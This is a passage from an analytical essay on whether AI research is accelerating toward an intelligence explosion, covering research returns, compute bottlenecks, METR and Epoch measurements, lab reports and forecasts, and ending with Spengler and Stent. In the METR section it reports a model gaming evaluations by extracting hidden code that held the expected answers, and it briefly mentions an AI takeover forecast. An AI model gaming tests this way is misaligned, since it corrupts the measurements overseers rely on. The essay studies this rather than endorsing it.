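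Full automation therefore isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. Sandberg gives the same threshold in a general formula, X′ = gX^φ, where the growth of X depends on X. If X is cumulative research effort, φ is r. X reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is above 1, and grows exponentially if φ is exactly 1. The speed explosion is the extreme case where r is infinite, because each doubling takes no more work than the last.

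Physical limits would end the r = 1.5 case long before performance became infinite. By the twentieth doubling, performance would be a million times its starting level, and the next doubling would take less than four days. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until they are as good as physics allows, from an outward explosion, which turns more and more matter into computers until the matter within reach is used up.

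A more ordinary limit would probably interfere earlier, since faster researchers can't speed up every step. Suppose training and testing a new system always takes at least a month. The r = 1.5 loop would then follow the table for about 54 months and improve performance some 2,000-fold. After that, performance could double only once a month, which is exponential growth. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell for the related point that a singularity could come late even after AI has automated research, because researchers can't do all the work in parallel.

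These limits rule out infinity, but a 2,000-fold improvement in under five years would still be extraordinary. Chalmers and Hutter both think that human brains and today's computers are very far from what physics permits.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues raised the best-known empirical objection in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that in many industries, products and firms, research effort rises while progress per researcher falls. In their most famous example, doubling the density of computer chips about every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

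The chip figures suggest that the loop could still work. In about forty years, density doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. If we use the number of researchers as a proxy for cumulative effort, r is roughly 5, and each doubling took only about 15 percent more work than the last. With r = 5, the speed explosion takes about 56 months instead of 48.

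Chip density is not the same as ability to do research, though, and new chips need new factories, which don't get built faster just because a design is ready sooner. The calculation shows only that falling research productivity doesn't rule out the loop. Progress slows if the work gets harder faster than the researchers improve.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. They report that Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) found much the same for software and AI algorithms. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress would therefore slow. But when AI helps improve AI, each improvement adds to the research effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points to earlier cases in which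 progress could speed up even though each step took more work. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and spared them from repeating what others had done.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, though he notes that it has many defenders, including Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and a nontrivial minority of AI researchers. His objection is strongest against the idea that returns stay high indefinitely. If r started at 1.5 and fell to 0.9 after ten doublings, progress would stop accelerating at that point, and each later doubling would take about 8 percent longer than the one before.

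But by then performance would have increased a thousandfold. Chalmers replies to such doubts that proportionality has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to get from AI+ to AI++. He adds that speed could make up for much of what intelligence lacks. A being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in years would be far beyond us even if it were no cleverer than they were. So Thorstad could be right about long-run growth, and the world could still go through something close to a singularity first, depending on how soon returns fall. Nobody has measured that for systems more capable than people.

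### Computing power, experiments and data

An AI system that does research needs computing power both to run and to test its ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 percent. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same computers, experiments would have to wait a very long time to run.

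How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A good researcher may learn more from one well-chosen test than a poor one learns from ten. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this trade-off in 2025, using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive. This is a serious gap because the trade-off could determine whether the loop speeds up at all.

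Better algorithms may also be useless without bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the efficiency of AI algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a deliberately extreme formula in which capability is the training compute T multiplied by whichever is smaller, T or the quality of the algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising the quality of the algorithms to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless T also rises. But they add that algorithms that work well on small computers may exist, and that developers have had little reason to look for them because they have been expanding their computers so quickly.

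AI may also speed up only some of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them practically free. The total cost falls by about half, and further progress on that stage saves almost nothing more. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest gains at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI gets better at whatever is holding it back.

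Data could be another bottleneck. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most progress in algorithms was really progress in data. Developers can probably benefit only once from filtering a model's training text, but AI systems may be able to help create new training tasks.

Money can relieve some of these shortages. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. This economic loop is slower, because manufacturing chips and building data centers takes time. It also still depends on outside investors, who pay for most of what the laboratories spend. Investors who expect a singularity may pay in advance for the computers it would need, but they can also change their minds.

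### What "more intelligent" would mean

Good and Chalmers both assume that the intelligence of different systems can be compared. Chalmers concedes that whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion depends on the scale. Suppose four generations of machines score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, they score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the same growth looks steady. He asks only for a measure that roughly agrees with our intuitions, which is reasonable for comparing people with mice but doesn't help much with machines unlike either.

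Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if nobody experiences one. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world that runs faster and faster. If everything inside speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice no change. People outside see the activity accelerate, but they soon can't follow it and may not even recognize it as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

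Chalmers answers that a perfectly uniform speed-up is unlikely, so the inhabitants would probably have something slower to compare themselves with. He also says the argument can do without the word "intelligence". It needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as science, that improves along with it. Both are easier to measure than intelligence in general.

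This makes the argument clearer but also shows another way it could fail. Programming ability might grow explosively while science, diplomacy or common sense lags behind, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, but people need months to judge many other kinds of work. The loop could then produce remarkable mathematics and software while most of the economy changed slowly, which would hardly be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

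### How strong the loop is now

The question for Cunningham and colleagues is whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and the condition for it is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- r, the returns to research
- the rise in research productivity for each one-point gain in AI capability
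- the number of points that capability gains when algorithms become more efficient

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The choice of scale doesn't affect the condition. Doubling every score would halve each point's effect on research, but a given gain in efficiency would bring twice as many points, so the product would stay the same. This avoids Chalmers's problem with rescaling, though a single index can still hide the difference between narrow and broad capabilities.

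They estimate r by comparing the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort. Efficiency means how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. They assume that both triple each year, so r is about 1, the borderline value in the earlier table. Other estimates of efficiency growth range widely, from the figures by Gundlach and colleagues to a tenfold yearly gain, which Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2026 for the whole process of building a model. The next table applies the same method to each figure, assuming that effort triples every year. The last column shows how much one index point would have to add to research productivity for the acceleration to sustain itself.

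| Efficiency gain per year | r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The range for r includes all three worked cases, from slowing to explosion. It is wide partly because the lower estimates cover only the initial training on large amounts of text. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would mean an r of about 1.6. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than these rates, which would make r lower.

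How much a point is worth today is also a rough guess. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That works out to about 9 percent per point over the 16 points, well short of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration isn't self-sustaining at present.

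By their numbers, today's loop is much weaker than the one in the worked cases, where doubling AI performance doubled the speed of research. At 9 percent per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by only about 48 percent. If r is 1, each doubling would then take about 1.35 times as long as the one before, about the same as in the r = 0.7 column. AI has still been improving quickly because labs keep adding people and chips.

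The conclusion is probably right, but it depends on the estimates used. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7 percent, and the loop already passes it if the engineers' fourfold figure is correct. But tenfold is the highest estimate of efficiency growth, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In a 2026 survey by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain is only about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold in every row.

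The average since early 2025 could also understate the value of the latest points. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, the loop could cross the threshold before the average showed it. Forecasters have taken this possibility seriously but do not expect it. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study saw a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, saw an 8 percent chance.

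Even after the threshold is crossed, the loop would still depend on computers, and people could block their construction. Local opposition ended at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If computing power is the bottleneck, such opposition can slow the loop even if the opponents have no view about an intelligence explosion.

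## Whether AI progress is accelerating now

AI progress could be speeding up for other reasons even if the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. Progress could follow three patterns. The doubling time may stay constant, making progress fast but steady. It may drop once, say from seven months to four, and then stay there. Or it may keep shrinking, as hyperbolic growth requires.

A one-time drop in doubling time is hard to tell from a continuing one at first. Suppose performance has just started doubling every four months. If that pace holds, performance will be 8 times higher after one year and 64 times higher after two. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the last, it will be about 10 times higher after one year and 420 times higher after two. With a measure that may be off by a factor of two, nobody could see the difference after one year, but it would be obvious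 after two.

### Task length as a yardstick

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what scores on ordinary tests meant in practice.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. It runs each model about six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of independent work,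 since models usually finish much faster than people do. The professionals also start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would, so someone who knows it would need less time. The 50 percent is an average over tasks with very uneven results. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

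In January 2026, METR (2026) published a new table based on 228 tasks. These are some of its values, in minutes:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

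The horizon has doubled every 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. All three periods end on the same date, and the shorter ones leave out more of the slow early years. A single increase in the growth rate in 2024 would therefore give the same sequence, even if the doubling time were not continually shrinking.

Some of the change also comes from the choice of tasks. With the earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the growth between them look faster.

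The values in the table imply a doubling every 5.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every 3.7 months from there to Claude Opus 4.5. Across the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, the second doubling time ranges from 6 months at the bottom, which would mean no acceleration, to 2.5 months at the top. Later readings are close to the middle of that range. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

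The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the trend too.

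METR labels any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable, a warning it added in May 2026 along with its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and the January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the times for the rest. In June, cheating made another measurement unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it counted such runs.

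In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That growth is very fast, but its doubling time stays constant rather than shrinking.

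### A step up in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that Cunningham and colleagues use, can compare models even if they took different tests. Epoch AI explains the idea for a similar mathematics index in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Epoch scaled the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to make it comparable with the main one.

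Epoch AI reports that the best score on the main index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it cautions about the data from before 2023. In a later analysis, it describes the best scores since September 2024 as a straight line that rises 14 points a year. OpenAI, which keeps an internal version of the index, puts the rate since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The index therefore shows that the pace increased once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since then.

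This agrees well with METR's series. The energy investor and writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points, every four months. But the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from METR's sample of models and both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

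In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch tested the shape of the curve more directly by fitting eight formulas, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of four records and checking how well each formula predicted the following months. The records were the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index, and the programming test WeirdML. On the first three, the best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

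WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The evidence therefore favors a single step, though not conclusively. Several formulas with continuing acceleration fitted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch says it can't determine the growth rate precisely. A hyperbola is still possible, but these records can be explained without one. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbola, though most of the recent models that show faster progress came out after that test.

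A total can also seem to accelerate when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the overall growth rate moved toward tenfold. If each company kept growing at its own rate, the apparent acceleration would end once Anthropic made up most of the total.

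### Twice the pace inside Anthropic

The best evidence for a second step comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

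The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Earlier estimates, which did not include all three models, were lower. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7.

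Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the best public scores have shown no second step. According to METR, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

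METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it is very uncertain about this figure. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. These findings may be compatible, since a company can spend more on things other than training compute, such as experiments, data and staff. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

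In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research labor would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for easy discoveries running out sooner and arrives at about tenfold.

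Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In May 2026, it had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its wording, citing its own research on how badly people answer such questions (METR 2026). Cotra's calculation also assumes the doubled pace, so it isn't evidence that the pace has doubled.

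Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached it. By early November, the company had said in its filing for a stock market listing that it might meet the threshold "imminently", and Cotra thinks it already has.

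Crossing that threshold wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun, because Anthropic was still adding people and computers. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would accelerate after that. He thinks the report rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, because extra labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and isn't confident.

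### How much of the research AI does

Most figures on automated research come from the companies that sell the AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, and people still supervise the work. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

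OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI's later update *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents that usually fail at a day's work can hardly do several days' work alone, so the research intern depends heavily on human direction. The success rate also varies with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

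In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from the same data that progress on real work is far slower than forecasters believe. He estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. In METR's tests, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is four hours.

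OpenAI's figures support both the fast and the slow reading. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of OpenAI's two ranges of task length, gives the following horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but only slightly more reliable on short ones. The 80 percent figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those it is based on. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they gave the agents harder problems, both rows understate the progress. Even so, OpenAI's daily work doesn't seem to follow the pattern in METR's own tests, where the trend is nearly the same at 50 and 80 percent.

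OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If the smaller team with agents does as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers and far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. These are only stated preferences, but people probably think harder about losing colleagues than about picking a number in a chat poll.

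Judgment is a weak point in all of these results. Staff at OpenAI told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor still came mostly from people, though one researcher credited an agent with important ideas. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its employees found none of the designs useful. In two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. If people still have to choose what to work on, those choices will increasingly determine how fast research advances. But one of OpenAI's researchers wasn't at all sure that people would keep this advantage for long.

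### Forecasts whose dates are close

In 1993, Vinge forecast that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, no machine was superhuman in the broad sense he meant. He also gave a wider range of 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended.

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a person. He made a public bet on this in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that require hours of questioning. Since today's models can hold a short conversation convincingly, the bet depends on whether they can withstand a long one. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he made a much more extreme forecast, that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence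 at the time he wrote. Nobody has a scale for measuring this, so it is currently hard to say what would count as a failure.

Some newer forecasts can be checked much sooner. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz gives a little less than even odds that a system able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027, and says that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident.

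Experts have often expected AI to take longer than it did to reach milestones on tests with clear answers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

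Other forecasts predicted progress too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In AI 2027, a scenario that the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, models can by now complete software tasks that take people months. METR's January tests were too short to check this, but in OpenAI's data on its own research, models fall well short of it. Forecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly models would master problems with checkable answers, and some then overestimated how much that skill would carry over to ordinary work.

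### Why current dates are decades apart

Much of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different things. The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions about general AI. The weaker one requires a single system to pass a form of Turing test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn a difficult video game. The stronger one adds, among other things, that the system can direct a robot to assemble a model car. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be fully automated. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in spring 2026 about an AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

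| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, with robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | Better than top professionals | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Better than top professionals | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
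| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

The two dates from AI Impacts are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks. The wording of a question evidently affects the answer greatly, and the researchers can't have worked out both answers from one view of the future. Their answers were also unstable, since the same questions had produced dates of 2060 and 2164 a year earlier.

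The Forecasting Research Institute's dates would be later without the assumption that the milestone arrives before 2100. The panel gave that an 80 percent chance, so the experts' median date of 2050 implies only about a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) of reaching the milestone by then.

The starting point and the growth rate can separate two forecasts by more than a decade even when the milestone is the same. Take the date when AI can complete a month-long research task, or about 167 working hours, and assume that growth continues at a constant rate:

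| Measure | Horizon now | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success | 16 hours, May 2026 | 4 months | mid-2027 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 5 months | spring 2029 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes, October 2026 | 19 months | about 2041 |

The last row is the least certain, since seven months of rough data can't support a fifteen-year forecast. But it shows how two people who accept the same figures can disagree by a decade if one asks what AI can sometimes do and the other asks what an employer could rely on. A further speed-up like the one METR reports at Anthropic would bring all three dates forward, the last one most, because it requires the most doublings and each takes the longest.

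## Whether comfort ends the wish for progress

All of these dates depend on people continuing to try to build such machines. Chalmers thought that if anything stopped them, it would most likely be a lack of motivation, but he didn't explain why they would lose it. An older explanation is that progress makes people safe and comfortable, and they then stop wanting it badly enough to keep it going.

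### Spengler's hundred thousand engineers

In *Man and Technics*, Spengler (1931) dismissed the fear that industry would soon run out of coal. He thought engineers could always find another source of energy as long as enough gifted people cared to look, but he worried that they wouldn't. He guessed that it took "a hundred thousand outstanding brains" just to keep industry at its existing level. For fifty years, technical work had attracted the ablest young people in the West, but he thought they were now growing sick of machines. They played sports instead of doing technical experiments, wanted to get away from the big cities, and took up occultism and Indian philosophy. Employers, he wrote, were already noticing weaker recruits. The growth of the nineteenth century had depended on recruits who kept getting better, so even a standstill in their quality pointed to an end.

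Spengler gives no figures for any of this, and he had recently expected something different. In the first volume of *The Decline of the West* (1918), he predicted that the public would tire of exact science and that talented people would turn to other things. Swer (2019) argues in *The Decline of Western Science* that this prediction applied only to pure science, and that Spengler saw a clear future for technology. By 1931, Spengler thought the gifted were leaving technology too. His forecast changed so much in thirteen years that it probably owes a good deal to the mood of the time.

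He named two other symptoms of decline. Workers were revolting against industrial labor and, most seriously in his view, Western countries had given away their technical knowledge. He argued in racial terms that non-Western peoples had no inner need for technology and would throw it away once they had used it against the West. This claim was badly wrong. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, lists South Korea as one of only five countries where research and development (R&D) employs more than 2 percent of the workforce.

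Spengler writes that the engineers came mainly from city families with a tradition of comfort and culture, and he treats this background as a normal precondition for technical talent. In his account, their successors turned away from machines because they were tired of them, not because they were too well off to need them. Nearly forty years later, a biologist argued that comfort was the cause.

### Stent's feedback loop

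Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress limits itself. Vinge's scenario of the same name draws on this book. Dickerson and Delbrück (1970) describe Stent's argument in some detail in a pair of reviews in Caltech's magazine, also titled *The Coming of the Golden Age*.

In Stent's account, people who may go hungry need power over their surroundings to survive, so hardship gives them a desire for it, which he calls the will to power. Parents pass this desire on through the way they raise their children. He borrows Spengler's name for the resulting character, "Faustian man", after the scholar in the German legend who sells his soul for knowledge. Faustian people produce progress, which brings security, and secure parents then raise children with a little less of the drive. Stent thought this had been happening in the West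 since the nineteenth century, because of industrial wealth and liberal democracy, and he expected progress to level off within a few decades.

He pictured a society that is rich and mostly idle. A minority does the work that keeps everyone else fed and housed. A larger group, modeled on the beatniks of the 1950s, lives without much employment and looks for pleasure, while others, modeled on the hippies, no longer care much where reality ends and imagination begins. He called the last chapter "The Road to Polynesia". (Polynesia is an odd model for people without ambition, since Polynesians settled islands across the largest ocean on Earth.)

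The loop has a weakness even before anyone looks at data. Stent dates the decline of the drive to the nineteenth century, yet he also says progress accelerated up to his own time. Something, perhaps better education or a larger population, must therefore have made up for the weaker drive for over a hundred years, and he would need to show why it can't continue to do so.

The other difficulty is that negative feedback usually holds a system near some level instead of shutting it down. A thermostat turns the heating off when a room is warm and on again when it cools. If security slipped because nobody was developing new medicines or crops, hardship would presumably start producing Faustian people again. Stent's Golden Age is permanent only if security can last without further progress. That is possible, but a small maintenance staff would have to cope with every new disease and shortage using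 existing technology.

### Running out of questions

Stent's second argument is about the sciences. He believed that chemistry and biology had, or would soon have, few deep problems left. Physics had no natural end, he thought, but experiments were becoming too expensive, and it was less and less clear what physicists were ultimately trying to find out. He considered mathematics endless too, but evolution might not have equipped the human brain for the mathematics to come. He also expected further research to be less useful once science had overcome hunger, cold and disease.

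If people stop working on a science because all its questions have been answered, they haven't turned away from it, just as explorers didn't turn away from geography once they had mapped the coasts. A further claim, which does involve a loss of interest, is that discoveries become so abstract that they stop meaning anything to people, who then care less about making more.

Stent's main example was his own field, molecular genetics, whose history he divided into four periods: Classic, Romantic, Dogmatic and Academic. In the Romantic period, he wrote, physicists came into biology hoping that genes would reveal new laws of physics. By the Academic period, the field was respectable and dull, and the romantics had left. Max Delbrück, who directed the Caltech group where Stent worked from 1948 to 1950, doubted that any member had believed in new laws of physics, and said that the possibility had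 motivated only a few. If Delbrück was right, most of them had other reasons for doing genetics, and those reasons didn't disappear when the great puzzle was solved.

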